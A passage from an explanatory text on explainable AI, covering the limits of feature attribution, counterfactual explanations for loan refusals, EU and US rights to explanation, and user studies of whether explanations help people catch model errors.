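Her score at $32,000 depends on parts of the model that the attribution doesn't record. In one model, the score might fall by a point for every extra $1,000, giving her 38. In another, it might fall to 30 at $25,000 and then climb by two points per $1,000, giving her 44. Both models give 50 at the reference income and 40 at her actual income, and the attribution for her income is −10 in both.

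*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve.

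Imagine someone who has only the attribution and wants to decide between two possibilities, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". For any rule they might use, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The rule's sensitivity and specificity are its lowest success rates across all models where one possibility is true and all models where the other is true, respectively. A coin toss gets 50% on both, and the theorem shows that no rule using only these attributions can guarantee a better trade-off. The proof constructs pairs of models, as in the income example, that behave differently near the applicant but get the same attribution.

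The theorem applies only when inputs can take many values and the class of models is rich enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks meet these conditions, but the loan formula and linear models do not. It is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time around each case to see how the model's output changed, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

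Despite these results, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. SHAP values still correctly describe how an output differs from the reference, but it is a mistake to read them as advice about what to change. Anyone who can run the model can also test changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a network with ten inputs, whose output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where small changes matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so direct testing is realistic for a handful of suspicious pixels or a short loan form, but not for a whole photograph.

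### Deleting inputs to test an attribution

Researchers often test an attribution by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. This is called comprehensiveness, and it is one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compared.

But deleting a pixel or an address means replacing it with something else, so we again have to choose a reference. If the replacement is an address outside D, our applicant's score rises from 20 to 40. If it is a typical address from a sample drawn in D, the score stays at 20. Attributions that used the same replacement as the test will do better on it.

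The altered input may also differ from anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network's score can drop for this reason alone. They found no test that could separate the effects of unusual inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution, so they turned to axioms. They also reject checking whether a map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. A network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and a map that shows the leaf would score lower on this check even though it correctly shows what the network used.

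The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) deals with strange inputs by training a new model on data without the top-ranked inputs. The new model is trained on data with these gaps, but it is a different model than the one being explained. If the lender removes the address and retrains, the new model can rely on renting instead, and the address would appear never to have mattered. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need explanations often cannot retrain the model.

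### Fixing the question first

Defenders of attribution reply that most of these failures come from using a method to answer a question it was not built for. *General Pitfalls* recommends writing down the question before choosing the method. It gives the example of a model trained on 20 inputs that had nothing to do with the outcome. The training set was small, so the model learned chance patterns. SHAP showed that the model relied on many of the inputs. Another method, which shuffles each input in new data and measures how much the error grows, showed that none of them was useful. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs SHAP's result, while one who wants to know which inputs improve its predictions needs the result from shuffling.

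This is a good reply to the disagreement problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues give much the same advice. It helps less when the question is clear but SHAP still cannot reliably answer it, as with "would a small raise help this applicant?" A lender with that question should change the income on the form and run the model again.

The second defence is to test a method on models whose behaviour is already known, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did with its two-object pictures. The lender could train a copy of its model on records with an artificial penalty for living in D and check whether the attributions show it. If the reference came from D, every applicant in D would get a zero for district, and the lender would learn that the comparison was wrong before relying on it for a real audit. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because a method that finds a planted penalty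 of 20 points may still miss a real one of three points spread over several correlated inputs.

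## Explanations for people affected by a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan with a clean payment record". The lender can find this out by running the model on altered applications, without publishing the model.

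Someone who is refused a loan needs different information depending on what she wants to do. To correct her file, she needs to see every fact the lender used, since the mistake may be in one she would never have suspected. To contest the decision, she needs grounds for an objection, such as an input the lender shouldn't have used. To get a different result next time, she needs to know which input she can change. The explanation "You would have got the loan if you lived outside district D" doesn't help her get a loan if she can't afford to move, but it could be the best evidence she has for a complaint.

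### The smallest change that alters the decision

Let x be the facts about the applicant, f the model and y′ the output she wants. Wachter and colleagues look for altered facts x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the one she wants, y′. The second, d, measures how much the facts about her would have to change. The number λ weights the first term, and a program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

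The loan model has only three yes-or-no inputs, so we can skip the search and count how many answers change. The applicant who scored 20 needs 45. She has an above-median income and a missed payment, and she lives in D.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean payment record | 50 | approve |
| Address outside D | 40 | refuse |
| Below-median income | 10 | refuse |
| Clean record and address outside D | 60 | approve |

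The smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan is a clean payment record, so the lender can truthfully write, "You would have got the loan if you had not missed a payment." She then knows what to dispute if the missed payment is a clerical error, and otherwise that no change of income or address would have been enough without a clean record.

The lender's explanation doesn't mention that living in area D lowered the applicant's score by 20 points. Moving alone would not have changed the decision, so a search for the smallest change that would have done so leaves it out. She could read the letter without learning that the lender had considered her address.

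When inputs are amounts instead of yes-or-no answers, the result depends on how d compares changes to different inputs. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. Suppose an applicant is four points short, and a lender adds one point for every extra $1,000 of income and two points for every credit card she closes. She needs to earn $4,000 more or close two cards. If incomes typically vary by $8,000 and the number of cards by one, the distances are 0.5 and 2, so the program recommends the higher income. She might find it easier to close two cards, but d doesn't account for effort.

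A search for the smallest change can also pick out a quirk of the model. Wachter and colleagues relate their method to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The smallest change to a photograph may be scattered pixel adjustments that nobody can see, and the smallest change to a loan form may be an extra $3 of income, if the trained model's output happens to jump at that point. A developer should want to know about that jump, but it doesn't explain to the applicant why the lender considers her a risk.

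### Changes a person can make and rely on

If the explanation is meant as advice, the search should consider only changes the person can make. Nobody can become younger, and our applicant can't go back and pay on time. She can only wait until the lender stops counting the missed payment, and a helpful letter would tell her when that will be. The search also changes one input and holds the rest fixed, which people often can't do. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job also starts again with a short employment history, which another lender's model might penalize.

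This restriction can hide the information a person needs to contest a decision. A program that rules out moving house would show the applicant in D who scored 40 that her income mattered, but not that her address did. A lender could avoid this by running the search twice, once with the restriction to give advice and once without it to show what affected the decision.

The lender may also retrain its model while an applicant is following its advice. Suppose the applicant who scored 20 waits until the missed payment no longer counts, but retraining raises the basic penalty for living in D from 10 points to 16. She now scores 50 + 10 − 16 = 44, and the lender refuses her again. The lender could allow for this by recommending only changes that clear the threshold by a wide margin, but if it required a score of 55, she would need to move out of D as well. The lender could also promise to honour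 its advice for a year, which would protect her but might commit it to loans that score below the threshold under the new model.

Several options are better than one because the lender doesn't know what is easiest for each person. For example, an applicant in D with a below-median income and a missed payment scores 10. To get the loan, she needs a clean record, which would raise her score to 40, and either a higher income or another address, which would raise it to 50. If the lender told her only that the missed payment was the main reason, she might wait years for a clean record and still be refused. But for a model with many inputs, a complete list of options would be too long to read, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

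### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When companies rely on a contract or consent, they must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can ask for their data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

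Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

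The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It added several requirements:

- The company must give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.
- The company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its model is complicated.

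The Court wrote that, for credit profiling, a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" in effect legally require an explanation to be faithful. Equal weighting is a plausible explanation, but it wouldn't satisfy the Court if the refusal came from another calculation. Dun & Bradstreet would then have to explain why the two results differed. The judgment doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be, which is a problem for companies whose models nobody can fully interpret.

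Our lender's sentence about the missed payment would probably not be enough. The applicant has to understand which data the lender used, including her address. The judgment also treats a credit profile as a possible "result" of the processing. On that reading, the lender should tell her that another address would have raised her score from 20 to 40, even though she would still have been refused. A court could read the judgment more narrowly and require the lender to tell her only about changes that would have altered the decision.

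Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment, but the phone operator refused the contract. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the CJEU had dealt with this situation in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Automated scoring counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The rules can therefore apply to a scoring company even when its customer makes the final decision. A bank whose loan officers seriously weigh the score against other evidence has a better argument that Article 22 doesn't apply.

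### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with a model's help. Article 86, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

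The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the affected person a right to an explanation. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it overlaps with the GDPR. The article would matter most to an applicant whose loan officer considered a score but didn't rely on it strongly enough for the GDPR's rules to apply. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, campaigned for the right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it says the information should be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

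The Austrian social affairs ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that Article 86 of the AI Act would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

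The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the start date for all provisions that don't have their own. As the law is worded, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since then.

Few people may be able to use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. The EU has postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Omnibus also changed Article 111, which covers high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply. The Act will apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. A lender that already uses its model could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, or after that unless the model's design changes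 significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. It is unclear from the amended text how these delays affect Article 86, so an applicant refused today has a stronger case under the GDPR.

Some national laws go further for particular decisions. Since 2016, French law has let people ask how a public body used an algorithm in a decision about them, even if an official made the final choice. The answer must include the data and, where appropriate, the weights applied to the person's case. A list of weights would reveal the district penalty to the applicant who scored 20, though she might need help to work out what it meant for her.

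### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the US, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Telling her only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires anyone who acts against a person because of information in a consumer report to notify them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) noted in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that this includes employers, landlords and insurers.

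A year earlier, the CFPB had addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. The 2023 circular added that ticking a box on a sample form satisfies the rule only if the box gives a specific, principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both guidance documents on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*).

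The withdrawals left the two acts and Regulation B in force. The CFPB's list of withdrawn guidance also doesn't include the Official Commentary on Regulation B, its long-standing interpretation of the rule. CDIA, a trade association for companies that supply consumer data, quotes the commentary as requiring lenders to "disclose the actual reasons for denial". Lenders must do so even if the applicant can't see how a reason relates to creditworthiness. A complicated model therefore still doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons, but the CFPB no longer has a circular that states this explicitly.

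The applicant who scored 20 might learn more from an American notice than from the shortest counterfactual. The missed payment lowered her score by 30 points and the address lowered it by 20, so the lender would have good reason to list both. But she couldn't tell from a list of reasons that a clean record alone would have been enough. Like Shapley values, the list also depends on the comparison used. If the lender compares her only with other people in D, her address will not appear.

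### Trade secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell the woman anything more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in each case how much the person may see.

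This is a sensible compromise. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to give the woman its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. That would have revealed the method and perhaps other people's data. But without this information she couldn't have checked whether the company had described its calculation correctly, and there were clear signs that it hadn't. An authority can run the model and compare the results with the explanation without publishing either, but it needs the staff and technical skill, and the applicant has to wait.

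A counterfactual reveals more about a small model than a large one. Our lender refuses five kinds of applicant and approves three. If a competitor collected one letter from each kind of refused applicant, it would learn about all eight, because the letters also describe the changed versions that the lender would approve. It could then reproduce every decision, though it still wouldn't know the points. A few letters would reveal very little of a model with thirty inputs, but a competitor with many thousands of letters could still train an imitation.

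Lenders also worry that applicants will game the model. Applicants who start paying on time are not a problem, but someone who gives a cousin's address outside D gets a higher score with the same risk of default. Lenders can check addresses, and they should ask whether the model should use any input that is easy to fake. The argument for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where people who learn which behaviour raises suspicion can avoid it and continue the fraud.

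In credit, neither objection justifies refusing to tell an applicant which facts the lender used and which changes would have altered the decision. They do give the lender a reason to keep the exact weights from the public, as long as an authority can inspect them.

### Five true letters that never mention the district

Suppose our lender sends every refused applicant one counterfactual, and always chooses a change as small as any that would work.

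| Income above median | Missed payment | Lives in D | Score | What would have got the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 40 | Above-median income |
| no | yes | no | 30 | Clean record |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | Clean record |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | Clean record and above-median income |
| yes | yes | yes | 20 | Clean record |

All five letters are true, but none mentions the district. This can happen without the lender intending it, because a program that rules out moving house as impractical would produce the same letters.

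The penalty becomes visible when someone compares the letters of two applicants who both have below-median incomes and missed payments, but only one of whom lives in D. The applicant outside D learns that a clean record would have been enough, while the one in D learns that she would also have needed a higher income. Neither sees the other's letter. The penalty is even harder to detect for the applicant in D with a clean record, because the person she should compare herself with got the loan and so received no letter.

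Even if the lender always mentioned the address when it made the difference, people could easily miss the pattern. Suppose the address made the difference in 2% of refusals. Someone who collects 20 refusal letters at random has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding none that mention it. They would need 149 letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and one case still wouldn't show how the lender treats D as a whole. An auditor has to compare approval rates across districts to find that out.

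Individual explanations can still lead to a wider investigation. A consumer organisation can collect its members' letters and look for pairs like the two above. A data protection authority that receives a complaint can obtain all the information it needs from the company under Article 58 of the GDPR, including records of people who never complained. The Austrian case, which began with one woman who wanted a €10 phone contract, led to a ruling that applies to automated credit scoring throughout the EU.

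## What people do with the explanations they are given

The woman in the Austrian case had a reason to doubt her explanation, because Dun & Bradstreet had also sent her a score that contradicted it. Most readers get no such warning. A loan officer who sees "missed payment: −25" beside a recommended refusal has a minute or two to decide whether the model is wrong. Experiments with several thousand people suggest that explanations often don't help people recognize a model's mistakes, and sometimes make it harder.

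### Three kinds of test

In the simplest test, called simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. An officer with the loan formula should be able to work out that an applicant in district D with a below-median income and a missed payment scores 10. If she can do this for new cases, she understands the model, but she may still not know whether its scores predict who repays.

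In the second test, people make a decision with the model's help. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because

change in overall accuracy = a × (change when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (change when it is wrong)

where a is the share of cases the model gets right. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when it is right and lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. The overall change is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10, or about +0.1 points. The explanations seem harmless, yet people now miss many more of the model's mistakes. Anyone who wants explanations to expose faults should look at the cases where the model is wrong.

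The third test uses the real task and the people who normally do it. These studies are expensive, and *Prescribing a dose of transparency* notes that researchers often use lay participants or oversimplified tasks instead. Some real tasks also have no set of correct answers to score against. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that medical experiments have mostly concerned diagnosis, where researchers can count correct answers. They can't do this when doctors choose treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

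Researchers can also give people false explanations to see whether the content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors chose an insulin dose alone, then with a model's suggestion, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation's numbers among the inputs. If doctors do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the real ones aren't giving them useful information.

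### Satisfaction and stated trust

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helped them find a problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Of these, 31 measured trust, and 15 looked at whether people could detect undesired behaviour, such as a model's use of an input it should ignore. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but tests of that understanding had mixed results.

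Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, showed how little a good rating can mean. They had 1,058 people guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a saliency map as well. There were three kinds of map:

- The real map came from the network that made the guess, and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face.
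- The wrong network's map came from a network trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. It often highlighted the background.
- The random map highlighted an arbitrary patch near the edge of the picture.

| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the map, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
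| Guess and wrong network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's guess helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the network. People still rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand. One participant noticed that the network had done badly at finding the face, but thought the ages sounded mostly right and "sort of went with it". The experiment was designed to detect differences of about a year, so it may have missed a smaller effect from the maps.

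Another problem with stated trust is that more trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians and other users, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted a kind of heat map. The survey couldn't show whether the map would have helped them notice a wrong diagnosis.

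*Prescribing a dose of transparency* argues the opposite, that measures of explanation quality should be subjective and specific to the field. Interviews are a good way to learn that doctors find a chart confusing or would never have time to open it, but doctors can't report mistakes they have overlooked.

### A readable model and a strange apartment

The people guessing ages couldn't see how the network worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom could read the whole model.

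In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The apartments and the predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

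People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at simulating it, though Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models in their policy problems. But the people who saw the weights didn't make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, they strayed as far from its predictions as people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box strayed from that model's predictions. On average, everyone would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

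The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. This happened again in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the prediction by about the same amount, perhaps because that apartment was less unusual.

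Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people with a screen full of weights may have overlooked the odd layout. Second, everyone had to write down what they expected the model to predict before giving their own estimate. People who saw the weights correctly expected a high prediction, and may then have stuck close to that number. People who saw a black box wrongly expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower number. If the second reason is right, people were worse at correcting the model because they had simulated it well.

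The fourth experiment had no simulation step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own simulated number can't be the whole reason.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. If an AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will improve their results.

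Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw its recommended answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

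On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added as an explanation. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve overall accuracy further. On both beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

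Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes and so learned to rely on it less.

A confidence score was hard to improve on in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues split the 50 reviews in each set in half by the AI's confidence, and anyone who reread only the less confident 25 would have come across seven of the AI's eight mistakes. The researchers first had to recalibrate the scores, because the network's original scores were unreliable. A lender that shows its officers uncalibrated scores can't expect the same result.

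### Data scientists who check a model before release

Developers know more about models than the people in these experiments, and have more time. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. Six used the curves of a GAM, and five used SHAP charts of a different model. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. For instance, they imitated a careless way of filling in missing values by changing the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at that age.

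Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem, but participants still found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant looked at the spike and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

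In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the other respondents that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to release the model. Only 18% of all respondents rated the model as not ready for release.

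People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the GAM charts had rearranged names. This supports the case for readable models, though people often misread the charts from both tools.

More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the rearranged charts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference among 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

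### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional knowledge protects people from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from nine case descriptions, six of which came with AI predictions. The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations in the form of images.

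Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% from baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. The clinicians knew a great deal about breathing problems, but that wasn't enough for them to see from an image that the model's reasoning was wrong.

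Other medical studies found more benefit from the AI's predictions than from its explanations. In one study covered by the review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further increase too small to be statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies, or 15.7% of those covered, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

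*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the advice in its experiment was always correct. Clinicians who agreed with every recommendation would have got a perfect score, so the experiment couldn't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

### Why people follow bad advice

People may treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with explained claims even when the explanation was wrong. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted charts they didn't understand because the software was popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Chu and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, since adding a real or random map to the network's guess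 didn't significantly increase people's trust.

Checking also takes effort. A rational person checks advice only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs that effort. Bansal and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each review they judged correctly and a $1 bonus for more than 95% accuracy. Someone who followed the AI on all 50 reviews would have earned $2.10 from these payments, and someone with a perfect score $3.50, so careful reading could add at most $1.40 for about 14 minutes' work. Mistakes in real use do more harm, but the same reasoning applies, and checks find errors less often as a model improves.

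The participants' own accounts are consistent with this. In a sample of their written answers, 9% mentioned using explanations to skim the text faster, and 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. People rarely used explanations to check the AI on the logic questions, where following an argument takes more work.

People's prior beliefs also affect how they use explanations. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, had 123 people predict how a model would answer questions about short texts. They had trained one model to ignore the question's meaning and answer with the question's last word, taken from the first place it appeared in the text. Asked when a Latin word was first recorded, the model would answer "recorded".

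Without explanations, people predicted this model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. In other words, they expected the model to answer as they would. The same habit can make a strange explanation seem sensible. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study saw that a model predicted higher incomes for widowed people and thought this was reasonable because they are more likely to inherit.

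González and colleagues also found that explanations could correct this expectation. When the researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest attributions, people predicted the bad model's answers 58% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. For a good model, integrated gradients did slightly better, at 84% against 79%. A developer who tested the two methods only on a good model would have chosen the one that was worse at revealing a bad model. These percentages may overstate how well both methods work, because the highlights can include the model's answer itself.

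### Explanations that are quick to check

If effort is part of the problem, an explanation should help most when checking it is much quicker than redoing the task. Suppose a language model reads forty pages of bank statements and recommends refusing a loan. If its only reason is that the applicant's spending "looks unstable", the loan officer has to read all forty pages to check this. If the model instead writes that she missed a payment on 3 March and gives the page number, the officer can check in a few seconds, and may find that the payment went through the next day.

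The experiment with the bad question-answering model gives this some support. With integrated-gradients highlights, people took about 17 seconds per question instead of 34, and were much better at predicting the model's answer. But predicting the model's answer is easier than deciding whether that answer is right.

An explanation can also be quick to check and still mislead. A highlighted opening sentence may be positive even though the review ends by telling readers not to buy the book. Someone who checks only the highlight will accept the wrong answer. In the loan example, the officer could confirm the missed payment and never learn from page 31 that the bank had refunded the fee and apologised.

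Bansal and colleagues tried to solve this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but they didn't make more correct decisions overall. Expert-written highlights didn't improve decisions either. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the expert-written highlights useful and 38% found the AI's useful, but accuracy was about the same with both.

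### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer first. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew they would get help from a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were as good at correcting the model's large mistakes as people who saw a black box. Having to think about each apartment first may have made them notice the extra bathrooms.

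This removed the harm from showing the weights but didn't make showing them helpful. Chu and colleagues also asked some people to guess an age before seeing the network's guess. Their final error averaged 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the network's guess immediately. Guessing first may therefore help only when there is something to notice, as with the three bathrooms. It also takes time, and a lender that introduced the model to speed up decisions may not want its officers to assess every application twice.

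A warning is a simpler way to help people correct a model's predictions. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants, some people saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's prediction more than people without the message, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The researchers could write this message because they already knew what was wrong. For an unknown fault, they suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but this would miss a fault that affects ordinary cases, such as the district penalty in the loan model.

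### Looking for faults separately from deciding cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read the model's weights, so they knew which apartments it would misprice. They saw that it added $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the apartment, and they note that this would have been harder to find in a black-box model. But the same weights distracted participants who were trying to price a single apartment.

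The doctors on the pneumonia project were in a similar position to the researchers. They judged the asthma rule as a claim about patients in general, without also having to decide on anyone's treatment. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also had medical knowledge, but they saw the explanations while diagnosing individual patients. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were free to look for faults, but most were unfamiliar with the census data, rating their familiarity at 2 out of 7 on average.

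This suggests that a lender should have experienced loan officers review the model's rules or curves separately from their daily work on applications. The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies differed in many other ways. The lender could test this by planting faults in the model and comparing officers who look for them directly with officers who see the same explanations during ordinary decisions.

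## Finding models that rely on the wrong signals

Shortcuts are easy to plant in a model, but most arise by accident, and the developers don't know about them. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

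### How a model comes to use a shortcut

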